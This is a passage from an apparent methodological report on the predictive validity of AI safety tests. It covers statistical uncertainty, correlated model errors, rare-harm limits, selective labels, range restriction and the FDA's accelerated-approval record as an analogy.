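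z = ½ × ln[(1 + r) ÷ (1 − r)]

95% interval for z = z ± 1.96 ÷ √(n − 3)

Suppose a test's scores have a correlation of 0.6 with the outcome they are meant to predict, measured across ten models. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.05 to 0.89, so the test could be a worthless predictor or an excellent one. This interval comes from Fisher's z-transformation, which converts 0.6 to 0.69 and gives a margin of 0.74 either way before converting back. With 100 models, the interval runs from 0.46 to 0.71. If the observed correlation were still 0.6, ruling out a true correlation below 0.4 would take about 56 models.

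A high correlation can mislead when it comes from only a few models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) tries to predict METR's time horizons from scores on other benchmarks. Scores on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, explained 97% of the variation, but only about ten models had both a FrontierMath score and a time horizon, and the paper warns that so few points can easily produce a very high figure. For 20 of the 38 benchmarks, fewer than five models had both a score and a time horizon. Time horizons are also test results. Outcomes from real use are harder to obtain, so even fewer models are likely to have both a benchmark score and a measured outcome.

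Yu and colleagues found that safety benchmarks typically report a single figure with no confidence interval. Adding an interval would not correct for selection, which can arise when developers fix or hold back the models that test worst.

### Twenty models that count as six

The formula above assumes that the models are independent. Models from one family often share training data, methods and safety filters, so the second one largely repeats what the first has already shown. For families of equal size, the effective sample size is:

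effective number = n ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

Here m is the number of models per family and ρ is the correlation within a family. Twenty models in five families of four, with a ρ of 0.8, have an effective number of 20 ÷ 3.4, or about 5.9. For an observed correlation of 0.6, this widens the interval from (0.21, 0.82) to roughly (−0.43, 0.95). Adding a fifth model to every family would raise the effective number only to 6.0, while adding a single unrelated model would raise it to about 6.9.

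Models from different developers are not fully independent either. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers judge how pairs of sentences relate, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. On the main set of 1,000 items, the models' mistakes had an average correlation of 0.39. By the same kind of formula, the nine judges gave about as much information as 2.2 independent ones, and adding more similar judges could not raise that number above about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their mistakes had been independent.

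Models sometimes share errors for no apparent reason. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although its researchers knew of no public link between the two. It also finds that more accurate models share more of their mistakes, so the effective number of independent models could shrink as models improve.

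These studies measure whether models make the same mistakes on questions. Estimating predictive validity requires knowing whether a test's predictions err in the same direction for related models, and that correlation could be higher or lower than the one between the models' mistakes. Analysts can check for it by leaving out one whole model family at a time and predicting its outcomes from the other families.

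The same problem affects types of behaviour. The simulation predicted nine of the 14 rises (64%, with a standard 95% interval from 39% to 84%). But it predicted all five rises at the release of GPT-5.1, none of the three at GPT-5.2 and four of the six at GPT-5.4. For GPT-5.2, it had forecast a fall in all nine categories. Because the errors cluster by release, the true uncertainty is larger than the interval suggests.

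### Harms that have not happened yet

If a harm occurs at rate p per use, the chance of seeing no cases in n independent uses is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3 ÷ n, which drug researchers call the rule of three. After a million uses without a case, the 95% upper limit on the harm rate is about three per million uses.

Medical researchers use the rule to plan studies. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, a study of an inhaled painkiller, had a planned sample of 1,250 patients. If none of them had a liver problem, researchers could be 95% confident that the rate was below 2.4 per 1,000.

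No failures in 100 uses gives an upper limit of 3% on the failure rate. That limit mainly reflects how small the test was and is not an estimate of the rate. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* says that anyone who reads "zero events" should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked. If a developer's monitors catch only half of all failures, the limit after a million uses with no detected failures doubles from three to six per million.

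A failure that occurs once in ten million uses has a 9.5% chance of appearing in a million uses. A 95% chance of seeing it at least once would require about 30 million uses. OpenAI's researchers acknowledge that a simulated release of a million conversations would probably miss such a failure.

Rare harms also make it hard to tell a good forecast from a bad one. A million uses will pass without a case 37% of the time if the true rate is one per million, and 14% of the time if it is two per million. Seeing no cases would slightly favour a forecast of one per million over a forecast of two, but could not establish which was right.

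Testers can set a tighter limit on the failure rate by concentrating on the situations where failures are most likely, then weighting the results by how common those situations are in real use. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 concerns dangerous chemistry, and testers run 100,000 such conversations without a failure. The failure rate within that topic is then below three per 100,000, so the topic adds fewer than three failures per billion conversations overall. A random sample would need a billion conversations to support the same limit. The calculation assumes that the test conversations resemble real ones, and it doesn't cover failures in topics that nobody thought to test.

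### Linking tests through shared questions

An analyst can get more data by pooling several generations of models, but the tests change too. A score of 60% on this year's version may be better than 70% on last year's if the questions are harder. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, separates the difficulty of the questions from the ability of whoever answers them. Its common two-parameter form is:

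probability of passing = 1 ÷ [1 + e^(−a × (θ − b))]

Here θ is the model's ability or, in a safety test, its tendency to respond safely. The question's difficulty is b, and a is its discrimination, or how sharply it separates stronger models from weaker ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty passes half the time. If its ability is one unit above the difficulty, it passes 73% of the time when a is 1 and 88% when a is 2.

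Researchers can use shared questions to put two versions of a test on one scale. Suppose the 2025 and 2026 versions have 40 questions in common, and researchers fit the formula to each year separately, setting the average ability of that year's models to zero. The shared questions have an average difficulty of 0.4 in the first fit and −0.3 in the second. Because the questions are the same, the 2026 models must be 0.7 units more able on average. If the units are the same size in both fits, adding 0.7 to every 2026 ability and difficulty puts the two years on one scale.

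Researchers can also give both versions to the same models. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) points out that this is much easier with AI than with people, because every model can answer every question. Researchers still need access to the older models.

With a common scale, an analyst can draw one calibration curve across several versions. Correlations are safer to calculate within each generation and then average, much as researchers combine drug trials. Pooling the generations could produce a correlation that reflects little more than the passage of time, because newer models might have both higher scores and better filters. Three independent generations of ten models, each with a correlation of 0.6, give a combined interval from 0.26 to 0.81.

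The method assumes, among other things, that a single trait explains the answers, and this assumption often fails for safety. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analysed up to 192 models on eight safety benchmarks. One factor explained 47% of the variation between models, while three explained 77%. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless requests that looked harmful, and truthfulness was almost unrelated to either tendency. A single "safety" score would therefore be a poor basis for predicting both harmful advice and fabricated facts.

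The formula also assumes that, among models of equal ability, those that get one question right are no more or less likely to get another right. The bAbI questions whose results depended on whether the answer was "wolf" or "sheep" break this assumption. Finally, the formula assumes that the shared questions are as hard for new models as for old ones. This fails when questions leak into training data, so test-makers should look for any that have suddenly become much easier than the rest.

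Estimates from few models are also unstable. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues divided their models into halves and picked the 25 most discriminating questions in one half. On AdvBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, those questions kept only 28% of their apparent discrimination in the other half. A statistical adjustment that pulls extreme estimates towards typical values raised this to 68%. In simulations, *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) found that adding questions improves the estimates of the models' abilities, but improving the estimates of the questions requires more models.

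When an archive has only average scores, researchers can treat a whole benchmark as one question, as Ho and colleagues did with 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They concede that no single number can capture a model's abilities. In their results, for example, several Claude models did better than predicted at coding and worse on a benchmark that uses images.

### When the test is obsolete before the outcome arrives

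By the time outcomes are known, the developer may have replaced the model and the test-makers may have replaced the test. Readers may then reasonably ask why it matters whether a 2025 benchmark predicted the behaviour of 2025 models.

Evidence about a testing method can stay useful longer than evidence about a single test. A long record of weather forecasts, for example, shows how far to trust the next one, even though the old forecasts are no longer needed individually. Similarly, OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-5.1 are now useless in themselves, but they belong to the record of a method that developers can apply to each new model.

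That record is still short. Across the nine categories, the simulation predicted the right direction seven times for GPT-5.1, six times for GPT-5.2 and seven times for GPT-5.4. The older test was right four, five and seven times. The simulation did better only on GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, for which the predictions were made after the fact. The two methods tied on GPT-5.4, for which the researchers froze their forecasts before seeing the outcomes.

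Claims about a method are best tested by counting releases, so this is a sample of three from one company. OpenAI also improved the simulation before its final GPT-5.4 forecasts, so analysts need to know which parts of the method stayed the same before they pool the results. Even a long and consistent record could mislead after a sudden change in what models can do, and the researchers warn against assuming that their method would still work after one. The record would grow faster if several developers used the same procedure and published their failures as well as their successes.

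### Rankings that do not carry over to new tasks

Checking a test against new tasks is faster than waiting for outcomes from real use. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) proposes ranking AI agents by how well their position on one set of tasks predicts their position on another. The paper calls this predictive validity, although the method uses no outcomes from real use.

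Their main evidence comes from a competition for agents that help maintain industrial equipment, described in *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026). Every team used the same language model and tried to improve the software around it. The organisers scored the agents on 11 public tasks, then on 11 hidden ones involving unfamiliar types of equipment. The correlation between public and hidden ranks was 0.69 across 20 teams in the planning contest and −0.13 across 13 teams in the execution contest.

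The second figure is striking, but its 95% interval runs from about −0.64 to 0.45, and *Beyond Static Leaderboards* treats it as only suggestive. The 13 teams had only five different public scores. The public leader fell from 72.7% to 45.5%, or from eight of 11 tasks to five. Luck alone could explain this drop, since an agent with a 60% chance of passing each task would pass between four and nine tasks about 94% of the time. An unreliable ranking can't predict anything well, so the low correlation may reflect too few tasks as much as a failure to cope with new equipment.

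The planning result is firmer and shows that some of the ranking carried over to the hidden tasks, although average planning scores fell by 11.3 points. Part of that fall was probably inevitable, because the organisers had entered each team's best public attempt, and the best of several scores is usually partly due to luck.

*Beyond Static Leaderboards* also cites a maintenance benchmark on which success fell from 84.1% for bearings to 42.7% for motors. This is a good reason not to apply a score from one type of equipment to another, but it does not show that the agents' ranking changed, because all of them could have scored lower on motors by a similar amount.

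Even a ranking that carried over perfectly to the hidden tasks would not be validated for a factory, because the organisers chose those tasks and defined success on them. The outcomes that matter in a factory include how often operators overrule the agent, how many of its alarms are false and whether incidents become less frequent. The paper acknowledges that it has no data connecting its rankings to any of these outcomes.

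## When the decision changes the outcome

A test is harder to validate when people act on its results. If a warning leads a developer to add filters or cancel a release, the predicted harm may never appear, and a correct warning then looks like a false alarm.

Suppose a test flags some models as dangerous. Without extra safeguards, the flagged models would cause 40 harmful events per 100,000 uses, and the others would cause 10. The developers give the flagged models extra safeguards that prevent 90% of the harm, and release the others as they are.

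| Models | Harm per 100,000 uses without safeguards | Harm per 100,000 uses observed |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 4 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 10 |

The test ranked the models correctly, because the flagged models are four times as dangerous. But an analyst with only the test results and the observed rates would conclude that the test ranks models backwards. Safeguards that prevent more than 75% of the harm would reverse the ranking. At exactly 75%, both groups would cause 10 events and the test would look worthless. More data would only make the misleading comparison more precise. The safeguards confound the comparison because they depend on the test result and also change the outcome.

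### Clinical warnings that trigger treatment

Hospitals have the same problem with models that predict patients' risks. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, describe a model that warns when a patient with sepsis is likely to develop low blood pressure within six hours. If doctors respond with fluids and hydrocortisone and the patient's blood pressure does not drop, the model seems to have overestimated the risk. The models that prompt the most effective treatments may therefore look the least accurate.

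Pajouheshnia, Peelen and colleagues (2017) measured this effect with simulated patients in *Accounting for treatment use when validating a prognostic model*. They built a model from untreated patients and tested it on 1,000 new patients, half of whom received a treatment that halved the odds of a bad outcome. When higher-risk patients were more likely to be treated, only 76% as many bad outcomes occurred as the model had predicted, although its predictions were right for untreated patients. The model also seemed worse at ranking patients by risk. Its c-index, the chance that it predicts a higher risk for a patient who has the bad outcome than for one who does not, fell from 0.67 to 0.63.

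Leaving out the treated patients corrected the overall count but removed many of the high-risk patients for whom accurate predictions mattered most. Inverse probability weighting was a better remedy. Analysts estimate each patient's chance of treatment, leave out the treated patients, and give more weight to untreated patients who had been likely to get treatment. This worked when treatment depended only moderately on risk and the researchers had recorded the reasons for treatment. It failed when 95% of patients with a risk above 18% received treatment. The c-index was then 0.57, lower than the 0.59 the researchers got by ignoring treatment.

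AI safety policies often resemble this last case. If every model above a threshold gets safeguards, there are no unguarded dangerous models for an analyst to weight more heavily.

Warnings can also bring about the outcome they predict. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a rule that denies a form of life support to patients with less than a 10% chance of survival. A patient with a predicted chance of 9% is refused and dies, and after enough such deaths an updated model predicts 0%. A milder version of this could happen with AI if a developer monitors flagged models more closely and so finds more incidents in them, which would make the test look better than it is. Analysts therefore need to know how hard the developer looked for harm in both flagged and unflagged models.

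Treatment is a problem only when the prediction concerns untreated risk. Pajouheshnia and colleagues point out that analysts need not remove a treatment's effect if it is part of usual care for the patients a model is meant for. AI forecasters should likewise state which safeguards they assume. Forecasts of 40 events per 100,000 uses without filters and 4 per 100,000 with filters can both be right, but if the system is released with filters, evaluators can directly check only the second against the observed rate.

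### Models that nobody released

Withheld models have no outcome from public use, so they belong in a separate category. Counting them as harmless would make every decision to withhold a false alarm, and counting them as harmful would assume that the test was right.

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) gave this difficulty its name. In its bail example, a court learns whether released defendants return for trial, but not whether detained defendants would have. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes the same problem at a company that made small loans. When an AI system would have rejected someone whom a loan officer had approved, the repayment data showed which decision was right. When the system would have approved someone whom the officer had rejected, there was no loan and so no repayment data.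 Medical researchers have long known a similar problem as verification bias, according to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026). It arises when only selected patients get the definitive test for a disease.

Evaluators can calculate the best and worst cases for the outcomes they couldn't observe. Suppose a test flags ten models. Developers withhold six and release four without safeguards, and three of those four exceed an agreed limit on harm. The share of correct warnings is then between 30%, if all six withheld models would have stayed under the limit, and 90%, if all six would have exceeded it. Reporting only the 75% found among the released models would hide this range, and those models may well have been the least worrying of the ten. D'Amour explains that data from two different decision systems can narrow the range, because each reveals outcomes that the other may have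 left unseen.

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) studied 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Which judge hears a case depends mostly on who is working that day, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. The researchers therefore used the behavior of people released by lenient judges to infer what some of those jailed by strict judges would have done if released.

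Compared with the most lenient fifth of judges, stricter judges jailed 13 percentage points more of their defendants and reduced failures to appear in court by 18.7%. Kleinberg and colleagues calculated that jailing the same number of additional defendants, starting with those an algorithm predicted to be the riskiest, would have reduced failures to appear by 32.9%. They didn't have to guess what jailed defendants would have done, because the calculation only involved jailing more of the people whom lenient judges had released.

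An agency that screens hundreds of small AI products could copy this design by randomly assigning them to stricter and more lenient reviewers. The design would not work for the most advanced models, which are few and mostly judged by their own developers. Even with random assignment, some outcomes would never be observed. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains that the usual corrections assume every case has some chance of being observed, which is rarely reasonable when experts agree on the clearest cases. If every reviewer would withhold a model that gives working instructions for a biological weapon, no release data will show what releasing it would have caused.

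### When only the best-scoring models remain

Withholding models also distorts the correlation between scores and outcomes among the models that developers release. If developers release only models with good scores, those scores lie close together, and even an excellent test will seem to predict little. This is called range restriction, and it is why the College Board's researchers corrected the correlation between SAT scores and college grades. *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test* quotes the psychologist Cyril Burt, who called it a "time-honoured fallacy" to judge an entrance exam by how well it ranks the people who were admitted.

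The standard correction is:

r′ = r × u ÷ √[1 + r² × (u² − 1)]

Here r is the correlation among released models, r′ is the estimated correlation among all models, and u is the standard deviation of scores among all models divided by that among released ones. If r is 0.3 and u is 2, then r′ is 0.6 ÷ √1.27, or about 0.53.

A u of 2 implies severe selection. If scores follow a bell curve and developers release models strictly by score, they would have to release only the top-scoring 27% to produce it. If they released 90%, u would be about 1.2 and the corrected correlation would be only 0.35.

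The formula is exact if three conditions hold:

- The outcome changes by the same amount for each additional point on the test.
- Outcomes are equally scattered around that line at every score.
- Selection depends only on the score.

Gross and Fleischman (1983), in *Restriction of Range Corrections When Both Distribution and Selection Assumptions Are Violated*, tested the correction when these conditions fail. They used six data sets from 913 schoolchildren and simulated several ways of selecting among the children. When selection depended partly or wholly on a second measure, the corrected correlation was off by at most 14% if they kept 90% of the children, but by as much as 37% if they kept 70%. In five of the six data sets, the corrected correlation was still closer to the truth than the uncorrected one. In the sixth, the relation became steeper and tighter at high scores, and the correction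 overestimated the correlation by so much that the uncorrected value was nearly always closer.

AI tests could easily violate the first two conditions. For instance, harm might barely vary among models a test rates as safe but rise steeply among the rest. Analysts who see only the released models cannot check whether this happens.

The third condition fails whenever a company bases its decision on something else, such as internal red teaming. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues show how much this matters in hiring research in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*. If an employer hires the top half of applicants by test score, the spread of those scores shrinks by 40%. If the employer hires on another measure that correlates at 0.5 or less with the test, the spread usually shrinks by no more than 10%. Researchers had often corrected for much more shrinkage than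 that, and Sackett and colleagues concluded that typical validity estimates had been too high by 0.10 to 0.20.

*Correction for Range Restriction* (Carretta and Ree, 2021) lists formulas for selection on another measure or on several at once. Carretta and Ree favour correcting, because raw correlations from selected groups are also biased. Analysts should report both the raw and corrected correlations, along with the u they used and its source.

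Calculating u requires scores for unreleased models, which an archive of released models lacks. It also requires deciding whether "all models" includes early snapshots and abandoned projects. Hiring research has the same problem. According to *Does IQ Really Predict Job Performance?*, the right comparison group is everyone who applied, but few studies have data on them. Developers could help by depositing the scores of withheld models, even if they disclose nothing else about those models.

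The correction does not remove the effect of safeguards. If safeguards have reversed the ranking and produced a correlation of −0.3, correcting with a u of 2 would change it to −0.53 and make a good test look even worse. Analysts therefore have to account for the safeguards before applying the correction.

### Recording safeguards and counting blocked attempts

The decision record should include the date each safeguard started or stopped and how much of the model's use it covered. Suppose the developers in the example add the filters three weeks after release, and harm from the flagged models falls from 40 events per 100,000 uses to 4. Over the same weeks, harm from the unflagged models falls from 10 to 8, although their safeguards have not changed. If use became a fifth less harmful for both groups, the flagged models would have caused 32 events per 100,000 uses without the filters. The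 filters therefore prevented 28 of those 32, or about 88%, instead of the 90% a simple before-and-after comparison would give.

Dates are less useful if the filters are on from the first day, as they should be for a model that might cause serious harm. There is then no period without filters to compare against. The record would still allow comparisons among models with similar safeguards.

Counts of blocked attempts can help estimate how much harm the model would cause without its filters. Suppose that, per 100,000 uses, the filters block 60 requests and 4 harmful events still occur. Adding the two gives 64, which is too high because some blocked requests are harmless and the model would have refused others. The developer can send the blocked requests to the unfiltered model in a closed environment and grade its replies. If 36 of the 60 produce a reply that would have led to harm, the estimate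 for the unfiltered model is 36 + 4, or 40 harmful events per 100,000 uses.

This estimate can be too high or too low. A person who rephrases a blocked request five times adds five to the count, while someone who expects to be blocked may never try. Graders also have to judge which replies would have led to harm, and nobody can observe whether they are right.

### Measuring a model with and without its safeguards

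Before release, a developer can run the same tests on the bare model and the complete product, then register a forecast for each, such as 40 events per 100,000 uses without safeguards and 4 with them. If the observed rate is 4 per 100,000, the second forecast was right.

That is weaker evidence for the first forecast than it seems, because the second forecast is the bare model's rate multiplied by the share of harm that gets past the safeguards. A forecaster who predicted a rate of 20 and a share of 20% would have reached the same 4 as one who predicted 40 and 10%, and would have looked equally accurate. Replaying blocked requests gives a partly separate check on the bare model's rate.

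If a model is withheld, the bare measurement may be the only evidence available. It can show that two tests agree about the danger, but it is not an outcome.

### Staged release and random assignment

In a staged release, a developer gives a model to a small group first and expands access if nothing goes wrong. This limits the damage from a bad decision, but the early results may not predict later ones well, because the first users are often invited testers or paying customers.

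The stages become more informative if the developer assigns versions at random. For example, a developer could switch on an additional filter for a random half of accounts. The other half would show how often harm occurs without the filter, and the difference between the halves would be the filter's effect. Balcarcel and colleagues recommend similar trials that assign whole hospitals or wards to use a prediction model or not, though they warn that these can take years. Hospitals can also keep a hold-out set, a group of patients who receive standard care whatever the model predicts. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) argues that when a model's predictions change care, updating it safely requires current data from patients treated without it.

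Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, calculate how many cases are needed to detect whether predictions change outcomes. They propose assigning predictions at random and comparing the outcomes. For the usual 5% significance level, the minimum number of cases in each group is:

N = 3.84 × [2(a + b) − (a + b)²] ÷ [2(a − b)²]

The same formula works for a filter if a and b are the rates of harm without and with it. For 40 and 4 events per 100,000 uses, N is about 13,000, which a popular chatbot reaches quickly. A filter that reduced harm only from 10 to 8 events per 100,000 would require about 1.7 million uses in each group. If harm were a thousand times rarer than in the first example, detecting the same 90% reduction would require about 13 million uses in each group.

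These are minimums. At exactly that size, a real difference would reach significance only about half the time, and repeated uses by the same person provide less information than the same number of uses by different people.

Random assignment suits fairly harmless failures, such as calculator hacking. But it would be indefensible to leave half of all users without a filter that blocks help with violent crime. For such a filter, a developer can compare two versions that it considers adequate, and study the model without a filter only in a closed environment.

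### Comparing cases on either side of a threshold

A fixed threshold makes weighting fail, but it allows a regression discontinuity design. If a clinic refers every patient with a risk above 18% to a prevention programme, patients at 17.9% and 18.1% are almost alike except for the referral, so a jump in outcomes at the threshold estimates the referral's effect. The design requires that the threshold strictly determines who gets the referral and that outcomes would otherwise change smoothly with risk.

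Odeh-Couvertier, Zayas-Cabán and colleagues (2025), in *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction models*, extend the method to models and thresholds that change over time. A patient scored 15% by an old model may differ from one scored 15% by its replacement. They therefore calculate the scores that patients would have received from other versions of the model and compare patients whose scores are similar across versions. In one simulation, the threshold rose from 10% to about 18% to keep referrals at 30% of patients. They estimated that referral increased attendance by 24.0 percentage points at the final threshold, close to the true effect of 24.7.

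That simulation used about 3,000 patients, whereas only two or three AI models may ever fall near a release threshold. The method is better suited to decisions about single conversations. The council with the tenants' chatbot could have staff check every reply with a risk score above 0.7, then compare how often serious errors reach tenants in replies scoring just above and just below 0.7. The council would learn how much checking helps with borderline replies, but not how much it helps with the riskiest ones or whether the score ranks replies well overall.

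The comparison also fails if people can push a score just past the threshold, because a model that a developer kept adjusting until it barely passed differs from one that passed without adjustment.

### Training towards a known test

Developers who know which test their model must pass have a reason to train for it. If the model learns to handle dangerous requests better, both its score and its behaviour in use will improve, as the test-makers hoped. But if it learns only to handle the test's own questions, its score will improve without changing the outcome.

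How training for the test affects earlier validation evidence depends on how evenly developers do it. If it adds 15 points to every new model's score, the ranking and the correlation stay the same, but a calibration curve from older models will underestimate the harm from every new model. If only some developers do it, the correlation weakens too. Suppose the correlation was 0.6, and training for the test adds variance that is unrelated to safety and equal to the original variance in scores. The correlation then falls to 0.6 ÷ √2, or about 0.42. The range restriction formula cannot restore it, because the scores themselves have changed.

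OpenAI's older safety test may be an example of a decision changing the outcome, since the company had reason to fix the failures that the test collects. Training on similar prompts could explain why GPT-5.4 passed every test prompt on non-violent crime but still broke the policy on it in use. A prompt set that was too small or too narrow could also explain this.

The OpenEval team proposes held-back questions, which can help distinguish these explanations because training for the published questions should raise scores mainly on those. The evaluation record should also note when the test became public and whether the developer used it, or questions like it, in training. Analysts can then estimate separately how scores relate to outcomes for models built before and after publication, instead of assuming that a correlation found in the earlier models still holds in the later ones.

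## Accelerated drug approval as a model for acting first and validating later

Drug regulators also have to decide before they know the outcome. A trial that measures whether a cancer drug extends life can take years, and some patients will die before it ends. Since 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has let some drugs onto the market on provisional evidence, on condition that their makers check afterwards whether patients benefit. This pathway, called accelerated approval, is medicine's closest match to releasing an AI model based on a hurried test. Its record of more than 30 years also shows where approving first and checking later tends to fail.

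### How the pathway works

Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond (2026), in *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway*, trace the pathway to the AIDS crisis, when the usual trial standards were delaying access to treatments for a fatal disease. It is open only to drugs for serious conditions with few existing treatments, and it has four steps:

1. The maker tests the drug's effect on a surrogate endpoint, a measure such as tumour shrinkage that stands in for the result patients care about, such as survival.
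2. FDA judges whether that effect is "reasonably likely" to predict a clinical benefit, meaning an improvement in how patients feel, function or survive. If so, it approves the drug, and the label describes the remaining uncertainty.
3. The maker runs a confirmatory trial to find out whether the benefit is real.
4. FDA converts the approval to a regular one if the trial succeeds. If the trial fails or never finishes, FDA can withdraw the approval, although makers usually give it up voluntarily at FDA's request.

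Each approval covers one use of a drug, called an indication, so a drug can lose one indication and keep others. In 2008, for example, FDA gave accelerated approval to Avastin for advanced breast cancer because it lengthened progression-free survival, the time patients live before their disease gets worse. Four later trials failed to confirm a benefit. FDA moved to withdraw the indication in late 2010, the maker appealed, and the approval ended a year later. Kaltenboeck and colleagues link the lack of a survival benefit to deaths from the treatment itself, which the improvement in progression-free survival had given no reason to expect.

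The surrogate result corresponds to the score on an AI test, FDA's judgement corresponds to the conclusion drawn from that score, and the confirmatory trial supplies the outcome. But FDA's judgement of "reasonably likely" is not a registered forecast with a probability, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for its decisions or tell whether its officials are well calibrated.

### How researchers validate a surrogate

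*Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment and reimbursement of treatments* describes a widely used framework that ranks the evidence for a surrogate at three levels. The weakest is a plausible biological link between the surrogate and the outcome. The middle level is an association between the two in individual patients. The strongest is evidence from randomised trials that a treatment's effect on the surrogate is associated with its effect on the outcome.

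A drug might change the surrogate without changing the outcome, so an association between the two across patients is not enough to validate the surrogate. Suppose 100 patients get standard treatment and 100 get a new drug. In each group, the 20 fittest patients live 20 months and the other 80 live 10 months, whichever treatment they get. Under standard treatment, only the tumours of the fittest 20 shrink. The new drug also shrinks the tumours of 20 weaker patients, without lengthening their lives.

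In both groups, patients whose tumours shrink live longer than the others, averaging 20 months against 10 under standard treatment and 15 against 10 on the drug. The drug doubles the share of patients whose tumours shrink, but average survival, the outcome patients care about, is 12 months in both groups.

To detect this, researchers compare whole trials. Each trial contributes one pair of numbers, the treatment's effect on the surrogate and its effect on the outcome. Here are five invented trials:

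| Trial | Additional patients whose tumours shrank (percentage points) | Additional survival (months) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 |
| B | 20 | 0 |
| C | 30 | 3 |
| D | 40 | 2 |
| E | 50 | 4 |

The straight line that fits these trials best is:

additional months = 0.08 × additional percentage points − 0.4

The share of variation explained, written R², compares the errors left by this line with the errors from predicting the average, two months, for every trial. The squared errors add up to 3.6 for the line and 10 for the average:

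R² = 1 − (3.6 ÷ 10) = 0.64

The surrogate therefore explains 64% of the variation in survival benefit. For a new drug that shrinks tumours in an additional 25% of patients, the line predicts 1.6 additional months. With only five trials, though, the 95% prediction interval runs from a loss of about 2.3 months to a gain of 5.5. (A real analysis would also give larger trials more weight and allow for the error in each trial's estimates.)

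Many developers of Alzheimer's drugs believed that clearing amyloid plaque from the brain would slow mental decline. Kaltenboeck and colleagues report that eight plaque-clearing antibodies have gone through large randomised trials. They had a strong effect on plaque, but only two showed any sign of slowing the decline. FDA had given accelerated approval to one of the eight, Aduhelm, after its advisory committee voted against regular approval. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Confirming Hope*, FDA's statisticians had found no association between changes in amyloid and clinical results in Aduhelm's main trials.

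The same distinction applies to AI evaluations. A correlation between scores and harm across models does not show whether a filter that improves a developer's score will also reduce harm. The developer needs evidence from many such changes, including how each affected both the score and harm. OpenAI's comparison of predicted and observed changes between releases is closer to this than a correlation across models, but each release changed many things at once.

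### How many surrogates have strong support

The FDA publishes a table of surrogates that it has accepted or would accept. *Associations Between Surrogate Markers and Clinical Outcomes for Nononcologic Chronic Disease Treatments* (2024) looked for meta-analyses (analyses that pool the results of several trials) on the 37 surrogates in the table that serve as main endpoints in trials for chronic diseases other than cancer. It found none for 22 of them.

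The 54 meta-analyses of the other 15 surrogates covered 109 surrogate-outcome pairs. Only 59 of the pairs had a reported correlation or R². The researchers counted the evidence as strong if the correlation was at least 0.85 or R² was at least 0.72, a standard the five invented trials would not meet. Ten of the 59 pairs met it in at least one analysis.

Surrogates for cancer drugs do not look much better. The Federation of American Scientists cites a review of 15 validation studies by the FDA, one of which found a strong correlation between the surrogate and survival. England has a similar problem. *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment* examined cancer appraisals by NICE, which decides which treatments England's health service should pay for. The appraisals offered evidence from randomised trials for 11 of 37 surrogates and no evidence for seven.

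A missing meta-analysis does not prove that a surrogate is bad. FDA officials have said that they also consider biological evidence and the agency's own analyses of trial data. But the table does not summarise that evidence, so outsiders can't judge how strong it is. Drug makers treat a listed surrogate as acceptable regardless. AI benchmarks can gain authority in the same way when developers and officials use them repeatedly without ever asking what the scores have predicted.

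### What became of the approvals

Three studies give the main figures:

| Approvals studied | Number | Converted | Withdrawn | Still provisional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer, 1992–2022 | 167 | 61% | 19% | 20% |
| Cancer, 2013–2017 | 46 | 63% | 22% | 15% |
| Other diseases, 2013–2024 | 50 | 38% | 6% | 56% |

The first row comes from *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* (Tibau, Scheffer Cliff and colleagues, 2025), which followed the approvals until August 2024. The second comes from *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Scheffer Cliff, 2024). The third comes from a later study by Liu and others, which AJMC's *Concerns Persist Over Reliance on Surrogate End Points in FDA Accelerated Approvals* (2025) summarises. Because that study includes approvals from as late as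 2024, many of the drugs' makers have had little time to finish a trial.

In the first study, the median time was 3.1 years to conversion and 3.8 years to withdrawal. Of the 31 withdrawals, 12 followed a finding of no benefit, 10 followed concerns about safety or effectiveness, and 9 happened because there was no confirmatory data.

FDA can convert an approval without evidence that the drug improves survival or quality of life. In the second study, it converted 63% of the approvals, but only 43% had shown such an improvement after more than five years. The difference arises partly because confirmatory trials often measure a surrogate again. Liu and colleagues also examined 48 conversions of cancer approvals granted from 2013 to 2023. Nineteen were based on survival and 28 on a surrogate, most often progression-free survival, while one was granted despite a negative trial. Outside cancer,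 ten of the 19 conversions were based on surrogates, and seven of the 19 used the same endpoint as the original approval.

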